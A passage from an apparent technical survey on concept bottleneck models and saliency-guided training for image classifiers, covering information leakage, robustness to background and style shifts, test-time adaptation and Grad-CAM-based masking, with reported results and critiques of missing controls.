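One source is the training labels. Koh gives every photograph of a species the same concept values, which agree with the annotations of the individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A network can therefore match every concept label by identifying the species and outputting its list of attributes, without detecting those attributes in the photograph. The low concept errors in Koh's experiments, about 3%, are consistent with this shortcut. Leakage through yes-or-no concepts is also consistent with it, because each species has its own combination of values.

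Saralajew and colleagues investigated where the extra information enters by limiting how much of the photograph could influence each concept score. They replaced a ResNet-50 with BagNets, whose features each depend on one small patch, and then fitted a linear classifier to the resulting concept scores.

| Backbone | What concept scores train on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
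|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Concepts only | 90.4% | 43% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | Concepts only | 76.2% | 16% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Concepts and species | 70.6% | 55% |

With 33-pixel patches, species accuracy fell to 43%, close to the accuracy possible with the true annotations. Most of the ResNet-50 scores' extra accuracy thus seems to come from parts of the image beyond a local patch. But some of the drop occurs because small patches can cut off a shape or pattern that belongs to the concept. Changing the backbone may also alter more than the size of the visible area.

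In the last row, joint training raised the same BagNet's species accuracy by 12 points but lowered its concept accuracy by almost 20. It made the concept scores more useful for predicting species at the expense of how well they measured the concepts.

Some models also bypass the concept scores. A concept embedding model represents each concept with a list of numbers, and its final layer uses these lists, not just the single score that a person sees. Saralajew and colleagues found that such a model reached 76.9% accuracy on CUB, but a linear classifier using the visible scores reached only 69.7%. For an ordinary joint bottleneck, the figures were 72.6% and 69.0%.

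### What the remedies cost

One remedy for leakage is to limit how many concepts each prediction can use. In the example above, "handle" alone could not reproduce the gull score, whatever its weight. De Santis and colleagues compare bottlenecks in which the same number of concepts contribute to each decision. They report that earlier designs are often significantly less accurate than their black-box counterparts under such limits. Their own bottleneck, built from the network's learned features, was consistently more accurate than the earlier ones.

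Part of this accuracy loss comes from keeping explanations short, which also lowers accuracy in models without a concept bottleneck. In *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025), an ordinary classifier was the most accurate model on every dataset, but its sparse version did about as badly as a post-hoc bottleneck. A moderate limit on the number of concepts may be acceptable, however. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) reports reasonable accuracy with 50 concepts and almost no further gain beyond 300, regardless of the number of classes.

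Tapli and colleagues instead put a ReLU inside the layer that predicts the concepts, so that this layer no longer merges with the final one. Replacing relevant concepts with meaningless ones then lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points. But even with relevant concepts, the model reached only 82.27%, against 91.30% for the linear probe. Training it to imitate the probe's outputs raised this to 85.47%. A 25-point drop from there still leaves a model that uses random words about 60% accurate, compared with 1% for guessing, so plenty of leakage remains.

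They also propose a check before training. For each image, they take the 100 highest-scoring concepts and use entropy to measure how evenly the scores are spread. A perfectly even spread gives 4.61, and lower values mean a few concepts stand out. On ImageNet100, relevant concepts averaged 3.66 and Roman-law terms 4.50. On CUB, the gap was much smaller, with 4.31 for the human-chosen bird attributes and 4.49 for the legal terms. The check may therefore be least useful for classes that differ only in fine details.

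In the language-model agent study, GPT-4o fact-checks every pair of concept and class, and the classifier cannot count a concept as evidence for a class that never has it. This lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 76.95% to 74.63%, but raised an interpretability score from 39.6% to 79.3%. On flowers, accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. GPT-4-turbo assigns the interpretability score by judging whether the concepts are true of the class and sufficient to identify it. The score therefore partly reflects agreement between two closely related language models, and it does not measure whether the concept is visible in the photograph.

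Another approach requires the concepts in an explanation to be consistent with each other. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, arrange concepts in a tree and let an explanation follow only one path, such as animal, mammal, cat, so it can't include both "animal" and "vehicle". Their method recovered the correct concepts more reliably than earlier methods at similar accuracy, and it was more accurate than the other interpretable methods when there were few training images per class. But each path ends at the class itself, so the explanation partly contains the answer.

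Grounding checks directly test whether a concept's score depends on the right part of the image. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the bird that each concept refers to. In the concept embedding model, this lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than blurring a random area did. It still changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. In the 33-pixel BagNet, blurring the concept's own part had a much larger effect than blurring random areas.

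Even the BagNet, when trained on species-wide concept labels, based many of its scores for body, wing and tail concepts on the head, which is a good clue to the species. Training on the annotations of individual photographs reduced this bias but lowered species accuracy from 43% to 25%.

### Whether accurate features are easier to interpret

Shen and colleagues reported in October 2025 that pre-trained networks whose features give higher accuracy also tend to have more interpretable features. They express an image's features as scores for a set of concepts, keep only the strongest scores, and train a linear classifier on them. Their interpretability score is the share of the original features' accuracy that this classifier retains, averaged over different numbers of concepts kept.

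More accurate networks tended to score higher, especially within one family of architectures. This held for four ways of choosing concepts, including phrases from a language model and groups of similar image patches. On ImageNet, a ViT-B with 80.58% accuracy retained 97.4% of it, and the larger ViT-L, with 87.99% accuracy, retained 98.7%. This fits the small gaps Tapli and colleagues found with strong backbones.

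But the score measures interpretability only by how much accuracy is retained, so leakage can also raise it. The score shows that better features are easier to compress into concept scores, but not that people would understand those concept scores better or that each one measures the concept it is named after.

Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned networks with an extra loss that rewards accurate prediction from a sparse set of learned directions, which have no names. This raised a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 75.66% to 77.36%. In a shorter experiment, the network reached 77.07% with mild sparsity and 76.62% without sparsity, so most of the gain in that experiment came from the additional training and the second classifier.

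Named concepts can also improve a black-box model's accuracy. In *Intervening in Black Box*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025) fitted a concept model to imitate a network on classes the network often confused. They removed the concepts that contributed most to mistakes, then trained the network to imitate the corrected concept model. Accuracy rose by up to 2.64 points. As with the side task in Koh's experiments, accuracy improved without a bottleneck in the final classifier, which remained a black box.

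## Concept bottlenecks when the images change

Concept bottlenecks usually lose some accuracy on ordinary test images, but they might compensate with better accuracy when the images change. A gull has the same beak in a bamboo forest as on a beach, so a model that classifies birds by their beaks should handle a new background better than a model that can use the sand.

A concept bottleneck model $f(g(x))$ works on new images only if $g$ still recognises the concepts in them and the link $f$ has learned between concepts and labels still holds. The link is fairly likely to hold for birds, because their attributes stay the same wherever they are photographed. Recognition is less likely to hold up, because $g$ is an ordinary deep network and may have learned to infer "hooked beak" from sand in the background.

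### Birds on new backgrounds

Koh and colleagues tested concept bottlenecks on TravelingBirds, a dataset in which each bird species has its own kind of background in training and a different one in the test. The black-billed cuckoo's background, for example, changes from forest paths to coffee shops.

| Model | Species error, CUB-200 | Species error, TravelingBirds | Concept error, CUB-200 | Concept error, TravelingBirds |
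|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.175 | 0.627 | – | – |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.199 | 0.482 | 0.031 | 0.069 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.243 | 0.496 | 0.034 | 0.072 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.240 | 0.482 | 0.034 | 0.072 |

The joint bottleneck was 2.4 points less accurate than the standard network on ordinary photographs but 14.5 points more accurate on TravelingBirds, which has reshuffled backgrounds. Even the best bottlenecks, however, misidentified almost half of the birds there.

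Koh and colleagues explain the advantage by the fact that species share concepts. They kept only attributes that at least ten species have, so the network sees each attribute against at least ten kinds of background. For example, suppose all 200 species are equally common and 20 of them have grey wings, including the cuckoo. In training, the correlation between "forest path" and "cuckoo" is 1. The correlation between "forest path" and "grey wing" is much weaker, because the other 19 species have grey wings in 19 other places:

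$$\frac{0.005 - 0.005 \times 0.1}{\sqrt{0.005 \times 0.995 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}} \approx 0.21$$

Here 0.005 is the share of images with a forest path and 0.1 is the share with grey wings.

A network can still use the background to predict the concepts. Each place belongs to one species, and Koh's labels give every bird of a species the same attributes, so a network that memorised all 20 places could predict grey wings perfectly in training. This shortcut is harder to learn than "forest path means cuckoo", but the networks may have learned part of it, since their concept errors were about twice as high as on CUB-200. An error of 7% is also high for this task, because a concept is on average absent about nine times as often as it is present, so a detector that always answered "absent" would be wrong only about 10% of the time.

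The TravelingBirds results omit an important control, the network that predicts concepts as a side task, which had the lowest error on CUB-200. Without that control, one cannot tell how much of the 14.5-point advantage comes from the bottleneck and how much from the extra labels.

Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and warn that the result depends on the concepts and on the kind of shift. They do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust. A concept such as "near water", for example, would put information about the background into the bottleneck.

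Medical textbooks describe the signs that doctors look for, so they are a good source of concepts. In *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, Yang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to collect concepts from medical textbooks and research articles, and built bottlenecks called KnoBo for chest x-rays and skin lesions. Some of their 20 datasets are confounded, which means that a factor such as sex or race is correlated with the diagnosis in the training data but is misleading in the test data. On these datasets, KnoBo outperformed fine-tuned networks by 32.4% on average. That figure does not apply to unconfounded data, where an ordinary network has no such factor to rely on.

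### Deleting the background concepts

When a bottleneck contains background concepts, a person can find them by name and delete them. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, asked six people to do this for two models trained on Waterbirds, a dataset where most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. One model was a post-hoc bottleneck built on CLIP, and the other was PIP-Net, a prototype network for which people judged image patches instead of words.

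| Treatment | Post-hoc bottleneck, average | Post-hoc bottleneck, worst group | PIP-Net, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 25.8% | 71.9% |
| Delete the marked concepts | 61.2% | 13.9% | 74.4% |
| Delete, then retrain | 66.9% | 33.2% | 72.5% |
| Delete, then retrain with reweighted images | 80.0% | 55.6% | 74.2% |
| Delete, then retrain with reweighted and altered images | 73.6% | 51.9% | 79.4% |

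Deleting the background concepts almost halved the post-hoc bottleneck's worst-group accuracy, while PIP-Net improved slightly. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that this is because the post-hoc bottleneck has only about 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 for PIP-Net, so it has fewer concepts left to use.

Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, show which birds suffer from the deletion. Their model replaces the usual linear final layer with a sum of curves, one for each concept. For class $\ell$ and concept scores $g_1, \dots, g_K$, the class score is

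$$f_\ell = b_\ell + \sum_{j=1}^{K} f_{\ell j}(g_j)$$

The curves come from fitting boosted trees, which are large sums of small decision trees, and splitting the result into separate contributions with a method called the Hoeffding decomposition. Unlike a straight line, a curve can rise sharply once a concept becomes recognisable and then level off. A user can still plot and read each curve.

The Waterbirds model, with an average of ten concepts per class, used bird concepts such as "duck-like body" and background concepts such as "harbor" and "lake". Bénard and colleagues either set the contributions of the background concepts to zero or retrained the model on the bird concepts alone.

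| Group | Original | Background contributions deleted | Retrained on bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99.6% | 100.0% | 98.9% |
| Landbirds on water | 58.0% | 97.7% | 68.1% |
| Waterbirds on water | 89.3% | 36.1% | 82.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 34.9% | 11.7% | 41.3% |
| Average of the four groups | 70.4% | 61.4% | 72.7% |

After the deletion, the model labelled almost everything "landbird". To see how this can happen, suppose a model labels a bird "waterbird" when its score is above zero. The score starts at −3, a duck-like body adds 2, and water in the background adds 2.5. A duck on a lake scores 1.5 and is correctly labelled "waterbird". Deleting the water term lowers its score to −1, so the model labels it "landbird". The starting value of −3 worked only while the background could add 2.5. Retraining can raise it to −1, so that ducks score 1 and landbirds −1 on any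 background.

Retraining on bird concepts raised accuracy for waterbirds on land by 6.4 points. But the model was still 41 points less accurate for waterbirds on land than for waterbirds on water, even though its concepts no longer named the background. The likely explanation is that the background still affects the scores of the remaining concepts, so that CLIP scores "duck-like body" higher when the picture contains water.

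Bénard and colleagues also tested deletion on MetaShift, a dataset in which, for example, beds appear with cats in training and with dogs in the test. Deleting misleading concepts, such as "cat", lowered the average accuracy of a linear bottleneck over six such shifts from 85.0% to 78.1%, but that of their own curved model only from 84.8% to 83.1%. Without the "cat" concept, the linear bottleneck recognised no beds, while the curved model still recognised 82% of them, apparently because its final layer relied less on any one concept.

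Retraining can also make the model rely on the background again through different concepts. In Enouen and Galhotra's experiment, the post-hoc bottleneck's strongest concepts for landbirds had included "forest" and "tree". After people deleted these and the model was retrained on the same images, "bamboo" and "green primary color" took their place. The background still helped predict the labels in the training set, and some of the remaining concepts could still represent it.

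Enouen and Galhotra therefore change the training set as well. They record each image's scores $v_i$ for the deleted concepts, together with its label $y_i$. They then make a copy of these pairs with the labels shuffled, which breaks any link between background and label. A small classifier learns to tell the shuffled pairs from the real ones, and its estimated probability $\eta$ that a pair is shuffled gives the image's weight:

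$$u_i = \frac{\eta(y_i, v_i)}{1 - \eta(y_i, v_i)}$$

Suppose half of the training images show waterbirds, and 95% of each class appears on its matching background. Waterbirds on water then make up 47.5% of the real pairs and 25% of the shuffled ones, so each image gets a weight of $25/47.5 \approx 0.53$. Waterbirds on land make up 2.5% of the real pairs and also 25% of the shuffled ones, so each image gets a weight of $25/2.5 = 10$. After weighting, the two groups count equally.

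The full method also blends pictures of the deleted concepts into some training images without changing the labels, such as bamboo into a picture of a duck on water. This doubled the post-hoc bottleneck's worst-group accuracy to 51.9%, but the standard deviation across sessions was about 16 points, so the small difference from reweighting alone means little.

This shows that readable concepts are useful, since they let people point out the background without labelling it in thousands of images. But the gain comes from reweighting and altering the images, which can also help ordinary networks. Enouen and Galhotra's main comparison doesn't include an ordinary classifier on the same backbone. Sagawa's ordinary network, with a different backbone and default settings, had a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% on Waterbirds, so the repaired bottleneck is not clearly better.

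The repair can also lower average accuracy. In a second set of experiments, a language model, rather than people, marked the concepts. On CelebA, a dataset of faces, the full method raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%.

### From photographs to paintings and sculptures

A change of style affects concepts differently from a change of background. A sketch of an apple keeps the round shape but loses the red colour and shiny skin. In *Explaining Domain Shifts in Language*, Zeng, Su and colleagues (2025) try to make a bottleneck ignore what changes with style, using only photographs as training images.

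Subtracting CLIP's list of numbers for "a photo of an apple" from its list for "a sketch of an apple" gives a list $\Delta_{p,y}$ that stands for the change from photograph to style $p$ for class $y$. Multiplying it by the matrix $E$, which has one row for each concept, predicts how much each concept score will change. If $W$ holds the weights of the final layer, the change in the class scores is $W E \Delta_{p,y}$. Zeng and colleagues add the average size of this change to the usual cross-entropy loss:

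$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{p,y}\big[\,|W E \Delta_{p,y}|\,\big]$$

The average runs over all classes and 200 styles suggested by GPT-3.5, and $\lambda$ is 1. The added term is called a domain descriptor orthogonality regulariser because it is zero when the weights are orthogonal, or perpendicular, to the predicted changes.

Suppose going from a photograph to a sketch lowers the score for "red" by 0.2 and leaves "round" unchanged. If the apple class gives "red" a weight of 3 and "round" a weight of 2, its score changes by $3 \times (-0.2) + 2 \times 0 = -0.6$, and the penalty is 0.6. Training can reduce the penalty by lowering the weight of "red", but it can also keep that weight and offset its effect with another concept. If the score for "white background" rises by 0.3, a weight of 2 on that concept adds 0.6 and the penalty disappears. Such cancellation is harder with 200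 styles, but a low penalty still does not guarantee that the model has stopped using style-dependent concepts.

Zeng and colleagues added the penalty to three kinds of bottleneck and tested each on four changes of style. Accuracy on the new styles rose in all 12 cases, by 1.8 to 5.4 points. Accuracy on photographs also rose each time, by at most 0.7 points. The table shows the results for LaBo, whose concepts come from a language model. Zero-shot CLIP matches each picture to the class names without any training on the task.

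| Test images | Linear probe | Zero-shot CLIP | LaBo | LaBo with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings of birds | 61.40% | 52.77% | 56.24% | 59.60% |
| Clip art of animals | 86.75% | 90.26% | 84.15% | 87.66% |
| Sculptures of animals | 74.40% | 82.05% | 74.56% | 80.00% |
| 3D models of vehicles | 63.81% | 66.29% | 63.17% | 68.01% |

With the penalty, LaBo beat the linear probe on three of the four test sets. It beat the better of the two black-box models only on the vehicle set and was about 2 to 3 points behind on the other three. Zeng and colleagues also gave LaBo a two-layer classifier, so it differs from the linear probe in more than its concepts. Even with the penalty, a simpler bottleneck with human-written attributes still did worse than the probe on three of the four sets.

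The penalty doesn't require the concepts, because $W$ and $E$ appear only as the product $WE$, a single matrix applied to CLIP's features like the weights of a linear probe. One could therefore train an ordinary probe with the same penalty. The main comparison doesn't include this control, so the gain may come from describing the new styles in words rather than from the bottleneck.

The result also depends on how well the 200 descriptions match the style of the test images. When Zeng and colleagues removed the ones related to that style, such as "sculpture" and "statue" for the sculptures, LaBo's average gain fell from 4.3 to 2.0 points.

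They also tried asking the language model only for concepts that all styles share. This helped in some cases, such as when training on photographs or sketches from PACS, but not consistently. A shared concept can still look different in each style. Deer have antlers in both photographs and cartoons, but a detector trained on realistic antlers may miss exaggerated ones.

### Adapting to unlabelled test images

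Training cannot anticipate every shift, but a deployed model receives unlabeled images from its new setting. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) uses these images to adjust a bottleneck on top of a frozen backbone, without needing the original training data.

A distribution shift can be low-level or concept-level. A low-level shift, such as noise or blur, leaves the concepts in the picture unchanged, so the concept scores should stay the same. A concept-level shift changes the concepts, as when land replaces water behind a bird, so the concept scores should change but the label should not.

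A bottleneck can fail in three ways under these shifts, and their method, CONDA, has a step for each:

- Noise may disturb the concept scores. CONDA adjusts the direction in feature space that represents each concept, until the scores for each class are distributed much as they were in training.
- The final layer may give the wrong label when the concepts change. CONDA adjusts its weights.
- The concepts may not contain enough information for the new setting. CONDA adds a second, smaller bottleneck with new concepts.

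If $\phi(x)$ holds the image's features, $C$ the concept directions and $W$ the final weights, and a tilde marks the added bottleneck, the adapted model is

$$f(x) = \big(WC + \widetilde{W}\widetilde{C}\big)\,\phi(x) + b + \widetilde{b}$$

Before adaptation, the post-hoc bottleneck in their illustration was no more reliable than the black-box models under noise. Under a concept-level shift, it lost more accuracy than either a linear probe or zero-shot CLIP, the opposite of the result on TravelingBirds. One likely reason is that Koh's concepts were all bird attributes with training labels, while post-hoc bottlenecks can include background concepts and compute their scores from features that already mix bird and scene.

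Choi and colleagues report that adaptation raised accuracy by up to 28%, to about the level of the black-box models, and that the bottleneck's explanations fit the new images better. But the method changes the directions behind the concept names, so someone would need to check again that "stripes" still measures stripes, and the new concepts need names. As the formula shows, the adapted model is also still a single linear layer on the backbone's features, so adaptation can bring its accuracy closer to that of the best linear probe for the new images, but not above it.

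### When correcting a concept stops helping

A person can also help a bottleneck by correcting its concepts one image at a time. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* that, for many recent bottlenecks, these corrections help much less on degraded images than on clean ones, even though they should be especially useful when a person can still read the degraded image, as a radiologist can with a noisy x-ray.

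The affected models let information about the image bypass the concepts, usually because the concept list is incomplete. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues kept only a quarter of the concepts on CUB-200, a plain bottleneck reached 56.5% accuracy on clean images, compared with 71.4% for an ordinary network. A concept embedding model, which has such a bypass, reached 74.4%, so the bypass added about 18 points over the plain bottleneck.

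This advantage becomes a problem when images are noisy. In a plain bottleneck, correcting "grey wing" replaces the score with a fixed value such as 1. Once a person has corrected every concept, the final layer receives the same input for a noisy image as for a clean one. A concept embedding model instead computes two lists of numbers for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction only selects between them. Both lists come from the image, so the noise still reaches the final layer. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

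The main test used salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. Correcting every concept made the plain bottleneck as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, but the concept embedding model remained much less accurate on the noisy images.

Their own model, MixCEM, lets through less of the extra information when the concept prediction is uncertain. Each concept has a fixed list of numbers $\bar{c}_i$ that is the same for every image, and an image-specific list $r_i(x)$. The model combines them as

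$$c_i = \bar{c}_i + \big(1 - H(\hat{p}_i)\big)\, r_i(x)$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the predicted probability that the concept is present and $H$ is its entropy, a measure of uncertainty that runs from 0 to 1. If the model is 99% sure of a grey wing, the entropy is 0.08 and 92% of the image-specific part gets through. At 60%, the entropy is 0.97 and only 3% does. Training also drops image-specific parts at random, so that the model learns to work without them.

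On clean images with a quarter of the concepts, MixCEM matched the concept embedding model's accuracy of 74.5%. On noisy images it benefited much more from human corrections, by up to about 48% on a set of animal photographs with few concepts. Its accuracy without corrections was still poor. With noise in 5% of the pixels, it identified 29.7% of the birds, compared with 24.1% for the concept embedding model.

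Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also trained these models on TravelingBirds, which tests a broken correlation instead of noise. MixCEM beat a related model with a bypass by more than 10 points on the new backgrounds when the concept list was incomplete and every concept was corrected. A probabilistic bottleneck did better than MixCEM when the list was complete and no concepts were corrected. This bottleneck represents each concept only by fixed lists of numbers, so less of the background can reach the final layer.

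This gives some evidence on the control missing from Koh's experiment. All these models learned from concept labels, yet one that passed on less information from the image performed better on new backgrounds. The restriction itself therefore seems to help, although the models differ in other ways too. It also lowers accuracy on ordinary CUB-200 photographs, where the probabilistic bottleneck reached 68.2% and MixCEM 76.5%.

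MixCEM's protection may be weaker against misleading backgrounds than against noise. Noise makes the concept predictions less certain, and that uncertainty closes the bypass. But a network that has learned to infer grey wings from forest paths could be wrong with high confidence, leaving the bypass open. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues name another limit: nobody can correct a concept that the shift has made unrecognisable.

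### Small perturbations are a different test

"Robustness" can also mean that a model's answer stays the same when someone alters an image slightly, which is different from staying accurate on paintings or on images from a new hospital. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have reached opposite conclusions about bottlenecks partly because they tested different kinds of change. They cite one study in which bottlenecks resisted weak and moderate attacks better than ordinary networks, and another in which small attacks easily disturbed the concepts.

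To control the changes precisely, Zhang and colleagues used images from a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture. They altered each picture by adding noise to that list or by switching some of the generator's named concepts on or off. They then compared how often an ordinary ResNet-50 and a post-hoc bottleneck with the same backbone changed their predictions.

| Change to the generated bird | Ordinary network changed its answer | Bottleneck changed its answer |
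|---|---|---|
| Noise, size 0.05 | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Noise, size 0.3 | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| Noise, size 0.8 | 92.6% | 93.2% |
| 1 concept switched | 42.7% | 45.0% |
| 5 concepts switched | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| 10 concepts switched | 90.0% | 90.4% |

The bottleneck changed its answer more often at all nine settings tested on birds, six of which appear in the table. But with nine tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive would be 37% if the tests were independent. After correcting for this, only the 2.4-point difference with five switched concepts remained statistically significant. It comes from five random subsets of 200 images that could overlap.

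These rates do not measure accuracy. Switching 10 of the generator's 15 bird concepts can make the bird look like another species, in which case a good classifier should change its answer. Zhang and colleagues also used only images on which the two models initially agreed, and took the shared answer as the reference whether or not it was right.

On RIVAL-10, which has ten easily distinguished classes like those in CIFAR-10, both models rarely changed their answers. Even with 10 of 18 concepts switched, the ordinary network changed its answer 6.2% of the time and the bottleneck 6.1%. When Zhang and colleagues made the task harder by adding similar classes, the bottleneck tended to match or slightly outperform the ordinary network under noise and mild concept changes, but became more sensitive to large concept changes.

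Deliberate attacks on the generated birds also gave mixed results. The bottleneck was more robust when the attacker altered the generator's random numbers, but less robust when the attacker altered its concepts. A concept layer can filter out variation that does not affect the concepts, but it also makes the prediction depend more on them.

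## Training a network to look at the object

Concept bottlenecks change what information reaches the label. A lighter constraint keeps most or all of the ordinary architecture and encourages the network during training to take its evidence from the object. A person can then use a saliency map to check only where the evidence lies, and how useful that check is depends on how the map is computed.

### How Grad-CAM makes a saliency map

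Most of the work described here uses Grad-CAM, a method from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016). The late layers of a convolutional network produce feature maps, each a small grid that records how strongly one filter responded at each place in the image. Grad-CAM gives each map a weight for the class in question and adds up the weighted maps.

Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the response of filter $k$ in cell $(i,j)$, $y^c$ the score for class $c$ before the softmax, and $Z$ the number of cells. Then

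$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The derivative measures how fast the class score rises with the response in a cell, and averaging over the cells gives one weight per filter. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, because those cells probably belong to other classes. The last step stretches the small grid to the size of the image.

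Suppose a photograph produces two feature maps on a grid of two by two cells, one from a filter for feathers and one from a filter for leaves. If their weights for "gull" are 0.5 and −0.5, the calculation is

$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}-0.5\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0.5\\0&-1.5\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}2&0.5\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The finished map is brightest in the top left cell. If the bird fills exactly that cell, the map scores a hit in the pointing game, which checks only whether the brightest point lies on the object. The energy pointing game (EPG) measures the share of the map's total brightness that lies on the object, here $2/2.5 = 80\%$. Researchers often use such localisation scores to measure explainability.

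Selvaraju and colleagues present Grad-CAM as a way to avoid the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. An older method, CAM, required replacing the last layers of the VGG-16 network, which raised the network's ImageNet error from 30.38% to 33.40%. Grad-CAM works on the original network, so the error stays at 30.38%. It can reduce accuracy only when its maps are used to train the network.

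### Right for the right reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, gave an early and influential version of this feedback. They use a simpler map than Grad-CAM, the input gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the network's output. An annotator marks the pixels that should not matter, with $A_{nd} = 1$ if pixel $d$ of image $n$ is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The loss is

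$$L = -\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability. The second penalises the network for being sensitive to the marked pixels, and the third discourages large weights $\theta_i$. Ross and colleagues mostly set $\lambda_1$ to 1,000. If the sum of the log probabilities changes at a rate of 0.02 as a marked pixel gets brighter, that pixel adds $1000 \times 0.02^2 = 0.4$ to the loss.

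The method shrinks the gradients of irrelevant pixels instead of enlarging those of relevant ones, because even a relevant pixel should often have a small gradient. When a network is already sure of its answer, a small change to any pixel makes little difference.

Ross and colleagues added a grey square to a corner of every MNIST digit. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A small network that gets 96% on ordinary MNIST reached 99.6% on these training images but only 55% on the test images. When they marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to the ordinary level.

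The penalty can also reduce the amount of data a network needs, even without a shift. In a set of tiny coloured images, either of two rules separated the classes, one about the four corner pixels and one about three pixels in the top row. With a penalty on everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without the penalty. This is the reduction in estimation error that Dziugaite and colleagues described, because the constraint excluded many poor models and kept a perfect one. Penalising the corners instead forced the network to use the harder rule, and accuracy fell unless there was plenty of data.

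These problems are unusually simple because the annotator knows exactly which pixels are misleading. Choosing $\lambda_1$ is also difficult, because if the validation images contain the same grey squares as the training images, a network that uses the squares will have higher validation accuracy. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms of the loss are about equally large.

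### Masking every fifth epoch

Zunino and colleagues apply the idea to photographs, but they mask the network's activations instead of adding a penalty. They train a ResNet-50 on about 25,000 images from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes with hand-drawn object outlines, in ten classes such as "horse" and "skateboard". Training takes 50 epochs, or passes through the data. Four out of five are ordinary. In every fifth epoch, each image goes through these steps:

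1. Compute the Grad-CAM map for the correct class from the network's last block of layers.
2. Find the brightest cell of the map.
3. If that cell lies on the object, keep every cell where the map is above zero.
4. If it lies elsewhere, keep only the cells inside the object's outline.
5. Set the activations in all other cells to zero, then compute the loss and update the weights as usual.

Suppose the map for a soccer ball has a value of 0.9 on the ball and 0.3 on the grass. The mask keeps both because the peak is on the ball. If the values were reversed, the mask would keep only the ball. The method therefore allows some evidence from the background, as long as the strongest evidence comes from the object.

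On MSCOCO validation images, the ordinary network reached 61.87% and the masked one 62.04%, averaged over three runs. This is a difference of about 27 in 16,000 images, so masking had no noticeable effect on familiar data. Zunino and colleagues also tested both networks on six kinds of image absent from training: computer graphics, clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches. Averaged over these domains, masking raised accuracy by 2.56% in relative terms, or roughly 1.3 percentage points, given the masked network's average accuracy of 51.3%.

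The gain depends on the settings. Masking every tenth epoch instead of every fifth gives an average of 50.6%, and masking after the third block of layers instead of the last gives 50.4%. The ordinary network gets about 50.0% by the same estimate, so these alternatives would lose at least half of the gain. Both comparisons use the six test domains, and the headline figure uses the best setting from each, so some of the 1.3 points may come from choosing settings on the test data.

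It is also unclear whether the object outlines are responsible. Zeroing part of a network's activations is a well-known way to prevent overfitting even when the cells are chosen at random, and Zunino and colleagues do not compare their masks with random ones of the same size. The outlines are also extra labels that the ordinary network did not have. But the improvement appeared in all six domains, and training on a smaller dataset, PASCAL VOC, produced a similar pattern.

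They advise against masking at every step, which they expected would make the network disregard context completely and hurt accuracy on both familiar and new images. They report no measurement at that setting, but the reasoning is plausible, because a small blurred skateboard is easier to recognise under a person's feet.

Zunino and colleagues also asked people which maps explained better. Most of the ten crowd workers preferred the masked network's map on 887 of 1,321 images and the ordinary network's on 209, and the vote was tied on the other 225. All the images were ones on which the masked network had already done better in the pointing game, about 8% of the validation set. The study shows that people usually prefer the masked network's maps on such images, but it doesn't estimate how often they would prefer them in general.

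### Learning the mask from labels alone

Object outlines are expensive, so *AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) trains its network without them. The network must learn which regions to keep using only image labels.

AIM adds a second pathway to an ordinary backbone. At each of the last two or three stages, a small network looks at the feature maps and produces a mask $B_\ell$ with a 1 for every cell to keep and a 0 for every cell to drop. If $S_\ell(x_\ell)$ is the output of stage $\ell$ and $T_\ell$ a few further layers, the pathway passes on

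$$O_\ell = T_\ell\big(S_\ell(x_\ell)\big) \odot B_\ell$$

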